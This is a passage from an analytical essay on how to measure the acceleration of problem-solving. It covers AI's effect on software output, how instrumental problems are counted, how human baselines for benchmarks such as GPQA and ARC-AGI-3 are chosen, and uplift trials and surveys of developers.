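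He and colleagues estimated how much AI contributed to this by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. But each reviewer's workload doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 per cent to 68.

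Bug fixes increased more than pull requests in general. The researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones in code that AI had written. If the defects were new, AI would be creating some of the problems it helps to solve, and each fix would still count as progress in a simple tally. The researchers warn that none of their checks measures the value of the additional code.

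*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a larger study that covers later steps in the chain. It examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

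| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI therefore raised output by 30 per cent or by more than 1,600 per cent, depending on the stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still perform, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

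A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If A is the code that reaches a stage, H is the human effort there, and both have equal weight, then:

output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent, because human effort becomes the bottleneck. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are.

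A released program is useful only if someone uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people need more time to find them, and we cannot tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger. Still, measuring progress by commits would have shown a near-tripling in a period when people used new apps no more than before.

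### Three ways to treat instrumental problems

We can exclude instrumental problems from a count, count them at the value of the ends they serve, or report them in a separate series. All three policies are reasonable, and the table shows how each applies to the cases so far.

| Case | Exclude | Count at the value served | Report separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denser chip | Nothing | A share of everything people do with it | A gain in tools |
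| A patch for a flaw nobody would have exploited | Nothing | The loss it could be expected to prevent | One more patch, with losses from attacks alongside |
| Arms-race solutions that cancel out | Nothing | Zero for security, less the cost of the research | Two solutions, with security unchanged |
| A correct proof nobody understands | Nothing, if understanding is the aim | The value of the results that rely on it | Truth settled, explanation still open |
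| An app nobody uses | Nothing | Close to nothing | One more release, with use unchanged |

Excluding these problems is simple and prevents double counting, but it means progress appears late in the count. If researchers spent twenty years building tools and then used them to cure five diseases in one year, the count would show two decades of stagnation followed by an acceleration. That would accurately reflect when patients benefited, but it would be misleading about when researchers did the work.

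In principle, a problem that matters only as a means should be valued by what solving it helps achieve. But this requires forecasting every future use of the solution and deciding how to divide the credit, so two careful people could reach very different totals. The method works best for old inventions whose uses are already known, so it is poor at detecting a recent acceleration in problem-solving.

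Reporting final and instrumental problems separately is the most practical choice. It requires no forecast, and a gap between the two series is informative, as the software figures show. The series for final problems should then be the measure of whether humanity is getting what it wants faster, while the instrumental series may give early warning of a change.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

The main objection to discounting instrumental problems is that people are bad at predicting which solutions will be useful. Number theorists studied primes for centuries with hardly any practical use in mind before cryptographers began using large primes to protect messages in the 1970s. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed Lean to check that software works as intended. Mathematicians later adopted it to check proofs. A count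 that credited basic research only once someone found a use for it would have undervalued both for years.

The objection is a good reason not to value a discovery at zero just because it has no known use. But it does not justify valuing every discovery as highly as the most successful ones, since people remember the primes and forget the results that led nowhere. Dellsén's formula suggests a middle course, because expected progress weights each possible use by its probability. If one basic result in fifty eventually leads to something worth 100 units, each result deserves an average credit of 2 units, even though nobody can predict which one will succeed. Estimating that average would require a sample that includes the failures.

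### When faster progress does not help

If we count instrumental problems by the value they serve, some can also have negative value, because solving them makes a bad outcome more likely. Bostrom therefore recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. The order of solutions matters because a world that developed the weapons first could solve problems just as fast and be in far more danger.

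Speeding up all progress equally would also speed up the creation of new problems. Suppose people solve 100 problems a year, while their inventions create 40 new ones. If everything happened twice as fast, they would solve 200 and create 80. People alive today would get better medicine sooner, which is a large benefit, but society would also meet each new danger sooner and be no better prepared for it. If most serious dangers come from human inventions, the long-run outcome depends much more on the ratio of problems solved to problems created than on the overall speed of progress.

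Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes a related argument more precise by asking what would happen if all progress came one year earlier. The answer depends on what ends human history. Suppose that history lasts five years and the quality of life rises by one unit a year.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 60 |
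| Progress one year ahead, same end date | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 65 |
| Progress one year ahead, end also one year earlier | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 50 |

If progress comes a year sooner and an asteroid ends history on a fixed date, people lose a year at the lowest quality of life and gain one at the highest. If an invention ends history, faster progress also brings that invention forward, so people lose the first year without gaining a later one. Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely or conclude that progress is bad. He argues that past improvements in living standards can't show whether faster progress is good overall, because they would look the same in both cases.

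Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view. It thinks people's ability to predict such effects is very limited, so it assumes by default that economic and technological development is good. That default is reasonable for a new tool whose effects nobody can foresee, but much less convincing for one with an obvious dangerous use, such as a cheaper way to make a pathogen, because the likely harm is easier to predict than the benefits.

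## Which people set the human level

Whether an AI system solves problems better than people depends on which people take the test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists three human scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. People with doctoral training in other fields got 21.9 per cent right, and experts in the relevant field got 81.2 per cent. A second group of experts, recruited by OpenAI, got 69.7 per cent. A model that scored 75 per cent would therefore do better than OpenAI's recruits but worse than the other experts.

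The choice of tasks matters too, since many people who would fail GPQA can solve visual puzzles that AI models failed to solve for years. Scores also depend on conditions such as the time limit, the tools available and the number of attempts. A definition of "human level" therefore has to specify the tasks and conditions as well as the reference group.

A test's official answers can also mislead, because many people may disagree with them. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests, mostly about subjective matters such as morality, humour and social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model could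 outscore people on that test just by learning the opinions of whoever wrote the answers.

Five reference groups are common, and each suits a different question. All five consist of people as they are. For now, the list leaves out people with better tools and imagined people without ordinary limits.

| Reference group | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Average adult | Does the system lack abilities that ordinary people have? |
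| Educated adult | Could it do work that needs general schooling but no specialist training? |
| Domain expert | Could it do specialist work, or help a beginner to do it? |
| Best performer | Could it do what hardly any individual can? |
| Group | Could it replace a team, a laboratory or a whole field? |

### The average adult

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve 100 per cent of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. The human figure does not necessarily mean that an ordinary person can solve every game.

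A human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people beat each game, not that most players did. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and gave each player one attempt at a game. It counted a game as solvable if at least two people beat it, and it dropped or revised games that proved too hard. In the published results for 25 of the games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of 14 beat another.

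The 100 per cent figure thus describes what a panel of about ten people can do between them. The average participant would have scored much lower, and San Francisco volunteers may not resemble the average adult elsewhere.

ARC Prize also compares how many actions players need to complete a level. It first used the second-best human as the baseline, then switched to the median because one lucky early choice could decide the best scores. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it still reflects better players than the typical participant. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels.

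### The educated adult

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with a broad sample of adults who have finished upper secondary education (roughly high school). They chose this group because many real tasks need knowledge that people develop through schooling and only fully acquire as adults. The sample should be demographically representative, but it would exclude adults who left school earlier, so its median score would probably be higher than that of all adults.

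Their proposal divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, researchers would report the percentage of people the system outperforms. Separate scores would show when a system excels at reasoning but has a poor memory, which an average could obscure.

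Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all of them. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be larger, though still well under half. A system that passed this test would have fewer weaknesses than a typical educated adult.

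They also consider a system that scores in the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would match almost anyone in the sample. They warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. For instance, a random sample of 1,000 adults would probably not include a leading mathematician.

### The world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everyone alive as the reference group. They want to rate the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is p, the difficulty level L is:

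L = −log_B(p)

The number of people who succeed falls by a factor of B from one level to the next. With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. An AI system's level would then show how rare its ability is among people.

Nobody has given these tests to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimated p with language models. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They told a language model these rates and who had taken the tests, then asked it to estimate the success rate for the world population, allowing for differences in age, education, health and language.

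The researchers checked the method by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking for the success rate of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, the models' estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate would have given an error of about 7 points.

The adjusted estimates were much less accurate on TIMSS, with average errors of 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjustment therefore made it harder to tell which questions were difficult. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because estimating results for the whole world also means allowing for large differences between countries.

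Romero and colleagues then used the estimates to check an existing scale that rates questions on 18 kinds of demand and assumes B = 10 for every kind. The table gives some of the values they found, with the share of people who would succeed at level 3 if the formula held exactly.

| Demand | Estimated B | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of material | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
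| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension and spatial reasoning | About 1 | Almost everyone |

If two systems reach level 3 on different demands, one system's ability could be much rarer than the other's. A value of 1 means that questions rated as harder were not harder for people, so the levels for comprehension are not very informative. For understanding other people's minds, the estimated difficulty even fell as the level rose, probably because there were too few hard questions.

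Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other areas. This is plausible, but the exact levels are not yet reliable enough to claim that a system outperforms a given share of humanity.

### Experts and best performers

Experts differ widely in training and experience, and each one's expertise is narrow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, gives an invented example in which microbiologists average 71.2 per cent on questions in their speciality and 58.3 per cent on another part of the test. A model that scored 65 per cent on both would be below expert level on the first and above it on the second.

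Experts are the usual baseline for such tests because the main fear is that a model could let beginners do what only trained specialists can. A baseline of average adults would be of little use here, because a model could outscore nearly everyone on biology questions and still know too little to help anyone make a weapon.

A best-performer baseline depends on how many people take the test. Suppose human scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The average person then scores 50, but the best of n people can be expected to score:

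expected best score = 100 × n ÷ (n + 1)

This gives 67 for the best of two people, 83 for the best of five and 99 for the best of a hundred. Researchers can raise the "human level" from 67 to 83 by recruiting three more people of the same ability.

Several AI tests use baselines of this kind. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI designs experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and had at least two of them attempt each task. It calls the best attempt the expert baseline, although the average expert would score lower. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measures the difficulty of mathematical programming puzzles by how long the five fastest solvers took. It acknowledges that this covers only one end of the human range, and that some of those solvers may have used AI.

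Comparing AI with the better of just two people can change the result. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people and an AI agent each tried to build the same AI applications. The agent scored below the higher-scoring person on most tasks, but neither the people nor the agent was consistently ahead. The participants could use an AI coding assistant, so their scores do not show what people can do without AI.

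### Human groups on Epoch's scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place several human groups and many AI models on one scale. It used a method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability from a large collection of scores. The method can compare even models that never took the same test. The lab added each human group to the data as if it were another model.

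| Group | Who it covers | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people from outside the subject | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | People with doctoral-level or professional expertise in the subject | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several such experts, with their answers or scores combined | 2.97 |
| Top performer | The best individuals, such as Fields Medal winners | 4.53 |

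On this scale, the gap between experts and top performers is as large as the gap between average people and experts. If the numbers are right, a model at expert level is still far below the best people.

The method assumes that the same tests are hard for everyone, but some tests are easy for people and hard for AI. The lab therefore removed eight of the 38 tests, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average human was rated more capable than the domain expert. This happened because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, where high scores raised their capability estimates a lot because AI models did poorly, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

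The lab also tried keeping all the tests and filling in some missing scores. Where average people had scored above 90 per cent, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, which suggests that missing data caused much of the problem. The sensible order in the table is only weak evidence that the scale works, because the lab produced that order by removing tests that did not fit the method's main assumption.

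The estimates also rest on very few scores, only two to four for most groups. The top-performer level comes from the best player on a geography test and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who each scored 90 per cent. One of the committee's two scores measures how often finance experts agreed with one another, not how well a committee would do.

The lab estimates that leading models passed domain experts around May 2025 and will reach top performers around October 2027. The second date is a straight-line forecast, and its margin of error does not include uncertainty about the top performers themselves. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the table does not show where the much newer models of late 2026 rank.

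A reader objected that average people and experts clearly still have jobs. The lab replied that it had compared accuracy on well-defined test questions, not the ability to replace anyone at work. That is a fair defence of the results, but calling a model a "domain expert" on that basis is misleading, since experts spend much of their time on poorly defined problems.

### How well researchers test people

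Poor testing can make any of these baselines unreliable. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines from studies of AI models. Their criteria came from research on measurement and AI evaluation, and they published them as a checklist for future studies. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Many claims of "super-human" performance therefore have a weak basis.

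Romero, Wei and colleagues list some of the main failings in studies that compare people with models. Researchers often test small samples of whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different sets of questions, and do not report the uncertainty in their results.

McCaslin and colleagues draw heavily on Wei's work in their own standard. It asks anyone who reports a human baseline to state:

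- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, with a margin of error, and any differences between the human and AI tests
- how much time and which tools they had, what incentive they had to do well, and how long they spent on a typical question.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why it has none and offer another comparison. Earlier AI models are one option, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the one before it can hide how capable they have all become.

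The margin of error can make it unclear whether a model outperforms experts. In another of their invented examples, 15 experts average 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 51.7 to 72.3. A model that scored 70 per cent would beat this sample's average, but the average for all such experts might be higher than 70.

Weak incentives can also make people look worse than they are. If participants rush through a test because they earn the same for any score, a model may outscore them without exceeding what they could do with more effort. Evaluators often try many prompts and tools to get the best performance from a model, so for a fair comparison they should make a similar effort with people.

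### Time, money and attempts

OpenAI's o3 results on the original ARC-AGI in December 2024 show how much these conditions matter. The test is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two o3 results for the same 100 puzzles.

| | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
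|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| Larger budget | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a score of 77 per cent for average crowd workers and 98 per cent for graduates in science and technical subjects. By those figures, o3 scored slightly below the average crowd worker on the smaller budget and above on the larger one, but below the graduates on both. But crowd workers averaged about 64 per cent on a harder public set of puzzles, and both o3 results would be above that average.

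Although o3 had reached the accuracy of many people, it was still more expensive than paying people to solve the puzzles. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, while o3 cost about five times as much on the smaller budget and 900 times as much on the larger one.

AI has since become much better at harder versions of the test. At least two untrained people had solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry scored 91.25 per cent on that version in 2026, up from 24.03 per cent the year before. Models have also reached the top of the scale on ARC-AGI-3, but their scores depend heavily on the software that connects them to the games.

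| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The alternative set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

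Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers criticised Astra's top score because it relied on OpenAI's proprietary software. The objection is reasonable when comparing AI companies, and ARC Prize uses its standard set-up for that. But OpenAI's software seems fairer when comparing AI with people, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and a model that loses its reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage.

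Matching conditions also means not giving the model extra help. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. ARC Prize points out that its human players had no such tools, so this result measures the model and its tools together.

By one rough estimate, the cost of AI is now closer to that of people. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, so the run covered at most 110 games and cost at least $171 per game. People received $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved. If they succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts, as in the public games, each solved game cost about $35. Astra was therefore at least about five times as expensive as people. Using the cost of a human attempt instead would make the gap look much larger, because it would ignore how often people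 failed.

### When a group beats its members

A group can do better than any of its members. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question and take a majority vote. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The vote is correct if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three are right: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3 per cent
- exactly two are right: 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent
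- the majority is right: 34.3 + 44.1 = 78.4 per cent.

If five people each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and answer independently, their majority vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time. With eleven people, this rises to 92.2 per cent. Voting helps only if members are right more often than not. If each had a 40 per cent chance, a majority vote of three would be right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

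People's answers are not independent when they copy one another, have learned from the same faulty textbook or are misled by the same wording. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and always give the same answer, their vote is no more accurate than one person's answer.

It can also fail when people never communicate, because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose each person has a 95 per cent chance on half the questions and a 45 per cent chance on the rest. They still average 70 per cent, but a majority of three is right on 99.3 per cent of the easy questions and 42.5 per cent of the hard ones, or 70.9 per cent overall, so almost all the benefit of voting is lost. Calculating a group's score from its members' averages will therefore usually overestimate it, and it is better to test real groups.

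When o3 answered a puzzle 1,024 times, it was more like a large group than one person. But its answers all came from the same model, so they probably shared many errors.

Another way to combine answers is to count a puzzle as solved if anyone in the group gets it right. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the original ARC-AGI test scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every puzzle. By this rule, three people who each have an independent 70 per cent chance of solving a puzzle would together score 97.3 per cent, compared with 78.4 per cent by majority vote. A group can achieve this in practice only if it can recognise a correct answer when one of its members finds it.

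Mathematicians can often tell when one of them has solved a problem, because they can check the proof. If 100 mathematicians each have an independent 1 per cent chance of proving a conjecture this year, the chance that at least one will succeed is 63 per cent. An AI system with a 10 per cent chance would be ten times as likely to succeed as any one of them, but much less likely than the whole field. The field's chance would be lower if they all tried similar methods. Still, comparing AI with individual experts can greatly overstate how much a new system adds to what humanity would have solved anyway.

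## Baselines that stay fixed and baselines that move

What humanity would have solved anyway depends on its tools as well as its people. An engineer in 1950 multiplied with a slide rule or tables of logarithms, and one in 2000 used a computer. Their brains were alike, but the second could solve many problems that the first could not. A claim that an AI is "better than a human engineer" therefore needs a date as well as a reference group. The date can stay fixed, so that every new AI system is compared with the same people using the same tools, or it can move, so that each system is compared with people using the latest tools.

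### People with the tools of their time

One proposed moving baseline is how well a person performs with the best technology available in each period. Current AI benchmarks can't usefully be extended back more than a couple of years, but this measure could in principle cover technology from log tables to language models, which would give forecasters a much longer record. It would still work if people stopped contributing anything, because a person with AI would then score the same as the AI alone.

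Tools speed up some tasks far more than others, which makes it hard to compare people with different tools on a common scale. Someone with a computer can multiply perhaps a billion times as fast as someone with log tables, but can't write a novel even twice as fast. AI might help a programmer write code 100 times faster, but it hardly helps with choosing a friend's birthday present. A common scale would also need tasks that people could attempt with primitive tools and still do better with modern ones, without reaching the maximum score. Multiplication wouldn't work, because everyone with a computer gets full marks.

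A moving baseline now includes AI itself, so it answers a different question from a fixed one.

| Baseline | What it means if an AI system does at least as well |
|---|---|
| A person with no tools | The system matches unaided human thinking |
| A person with the tools of 2019 | The system matches what people could do before useful language models |
| A person with today's best AI | People no longer add anything to AI on this task |

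A system can pass the second baseline long before the third. The participants in AppSci-Bench could use an AI coding assistant, so they were close to the third baseline. An AI agent would only have to equal them to make their help unnecessary.

### Why the average depends on the mix of tasks

Suppose that a worker with log tables spends half the day multiplying and half writing prose. A computer makes the multiplying a billion times faster and the writing twice as fast. As a share of the original day, the same work now takes:

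0.5 ÷ 1,000,000,000 + 0.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.25

The worker is therefore about four times as fast. With the same computer, the worker would be 20 times as fast if multiplying had taken up 90 per cent of the day, and about 2.2 times as fast if it had taken up 10 per cent.

These figures use the tasks the worker did before the computer arrived. Suppose the worker still divides the day equally afterwards, and so does far more multiplication. The multiplication the worker now does in half a day would take half a billion days with log tables. Measured on the new tasks, the worker is about 500 million times as fast, rather than four times as fast.

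Economists call this the index-number problem. It also affects measured inflation, which depends on whether statisticians price the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. Several kinds of index meet the basic requirements for consistent comparisons, but O'Donnell (2026) notes in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons* that none is uniquely correct.

METR (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI. In its example, a software engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour at first, and then AI cuts the time for a pull request to 30 minutes.

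| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 50% |

Measuring the benefit on the old tasks understates it, because this leaves out the gain from shifting effort towards whatever AI does well. Using the new tasks overstates it, because without AI the engineer would not have chosen to write eight pull requests. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, that value rises from 4 to 5.66, or by 41 per cent.

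In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the gain in value lies between the other two figures if people divide their time to maximise value and doubling the output of every task doubles the value. When AI speeds up all tasks by similar amounts, the two limits are close together and it hardly matters which figure is used. For the worker with log tables, the limits are fourfold and 500-million-fold. The square-root formula puts that worker's gain at about 45,000-fold, but if sums and prose were useful only in fixed proportions, the gain would be fourfold.

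The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. Either Cunningham or Whitfill now uses AI to build personal apps that would once have taken months. He had done almost no such work before, which they take as a sign that he did not value it much.

A similar problem affects an estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that experimenters would have needed 300 billion hours to match one year's output from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is about 15 years of full-time work for all of the world's roughly ten million researchers. Nobody would have spent that much time on this task, so the figure measures speed on a new task and greatly overstates the gain in value.

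Estimates for the whole economy also depend on the mix of tasks chosen. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people regularly use Claude for about 11 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80 per cent, a fivefold speed-up. A standard approximation multiplies the share of tasks by the logarithm of the speed-up, so 0.11 × ln 5 gives a productivity gain of roughly 17 per cent. METR thinks this is probably too high. A translator may use Claude for the passages it handles best, so a fivefold gain on those passages doesn't mean a fivefold gain on all translation.

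Fixing the list of tasks in advance makes results comparable over time, but the list becomes outdated. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the example of engineers who used to spend much of their time building basic parts of web pages by hand. Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely automated that work, and the engineers moved on to other things. A list written before then would now mostly measure how fast AI does work that people have stopped doing.

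### One mind or a whole civilisation

"Intelligence" can mean an individual's cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes materials, machines and many people as well as cognitive ability. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and in some groups perhaps 15 to 20 per cent larger. The human baseline for cognitive ability has therefore hardly moved since then, while the baseline for achieving goals has risen enormously.

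Exams such as GPQA compare AI with people in the first sense. How much a high score matters for progress depends on what limits progress. If the main limit is how well individuals think, a system that thinks better than the best researchers could make progress much faster. If progress also depends on mines, power stations, instruments and factories, such a system removes only one of many limits. In the second sense, the useful comparison is between a civilisation with AI and the same civilisation without it.

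Computers have been far better than people at calculation since about 1950, and researchers have used them heavily. Yet the world economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by only about 3 per cent in the 2010s. This is some evidence, though fairly weak, that individual thinking is not the only important limit on growth. It is weak because population growth also slowed, and because earlier computers did single steps and left people to do the rest. A machine that can do every step of a piece of research might have a much larger effect than all the earlier ones.

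The mathematical results of late 2026 show that progress can speed up sharply in a field that needs little besides thought. They are a poor guide to fields where researchers have to build equipment or wait for patients to recover.

### Estimating progress without AI

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to extend an earlier trend. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did roughly this when it looked for a bend in each series of discoveries. The method works best soon after AI arrives. If a field was growing by between 4 and 6 per cent a year, the high forecast is only 2 per cent above the low one after a year, but 21 per cent above it after ten. The trend might also have changed for other reasons, such as a rise in funding. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can no longer correct the forecast with new data from work done without it.

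A controlled trial avoids extrapolation by having people do some of their work without AI. In early 2025 METR asked experienced open-source developers to submit their own tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

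| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back some tasks. One developer did not submit tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did not finish any of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so AI was probably not the only reason people stayed away.

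If developers hold back even a few tasks from a trial, the trial can miss most of AI's effect on their speed. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and 2 with it. Together, the ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no effect.

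METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but METR would then have to choose which kinds to include. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay for work to be done more slowly without it.

Even in a perfect trial, the people working without AI would live in a world that has it. They would still use software that others had written with AI and build on discoveries AI had helped to make. The trial would therefore measure what AI adds for one developer, not what software development as a whole would have achieved without it.

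Surveys are cheaper and can cover many kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them from its own contacts, GitHub and universities. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. We should expect a gap in that direction if people use AI for many extra tasks of low value.

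The figures are doubtful because people have to imagine how their month would have gone without AI. In the early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven survey respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it also gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, partly because the sample was small.

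The remaining method is to compare fields that use AI with fields that don't. Suppose two fields each make 100 discoveries a year. One adopts AI and rises to 150, while the other rises to 110. If both would have grown equally without AI, then AI added 40 discoveries a year.

That assumption is hard to defend, because AI spreads first to fields where it works well or where money is plentiful. METR's comparison of software flaws with algorithms has this weakness. The comparison also fails as AI spreads. If the second field quietly uses AI for some of its work, part of its growth is due to AI, and 40 is too low. If its best researchers leave to join the first field, 40 is too high. By the time nearly every field uses AI, the few that don't are probably unusual in other ways.

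Once AI is everywhere, none of these methods can estimate what would have happened without it. The best protection is to record rates of progress, and the tasks people spend time on, before a new tool spreads. It is already too late to do much of this for language models.

### What a century in a decade would take

In their forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as what people would achieve in the next hundred years if research effort kept growing by 4 per cent a year, about its average since 1930. They use an equation that links growth to research effort and the level of technology, with λ (duplication of work) at 0.75 and β (how fast ideas get harder to find) at 2.4. Technology then grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

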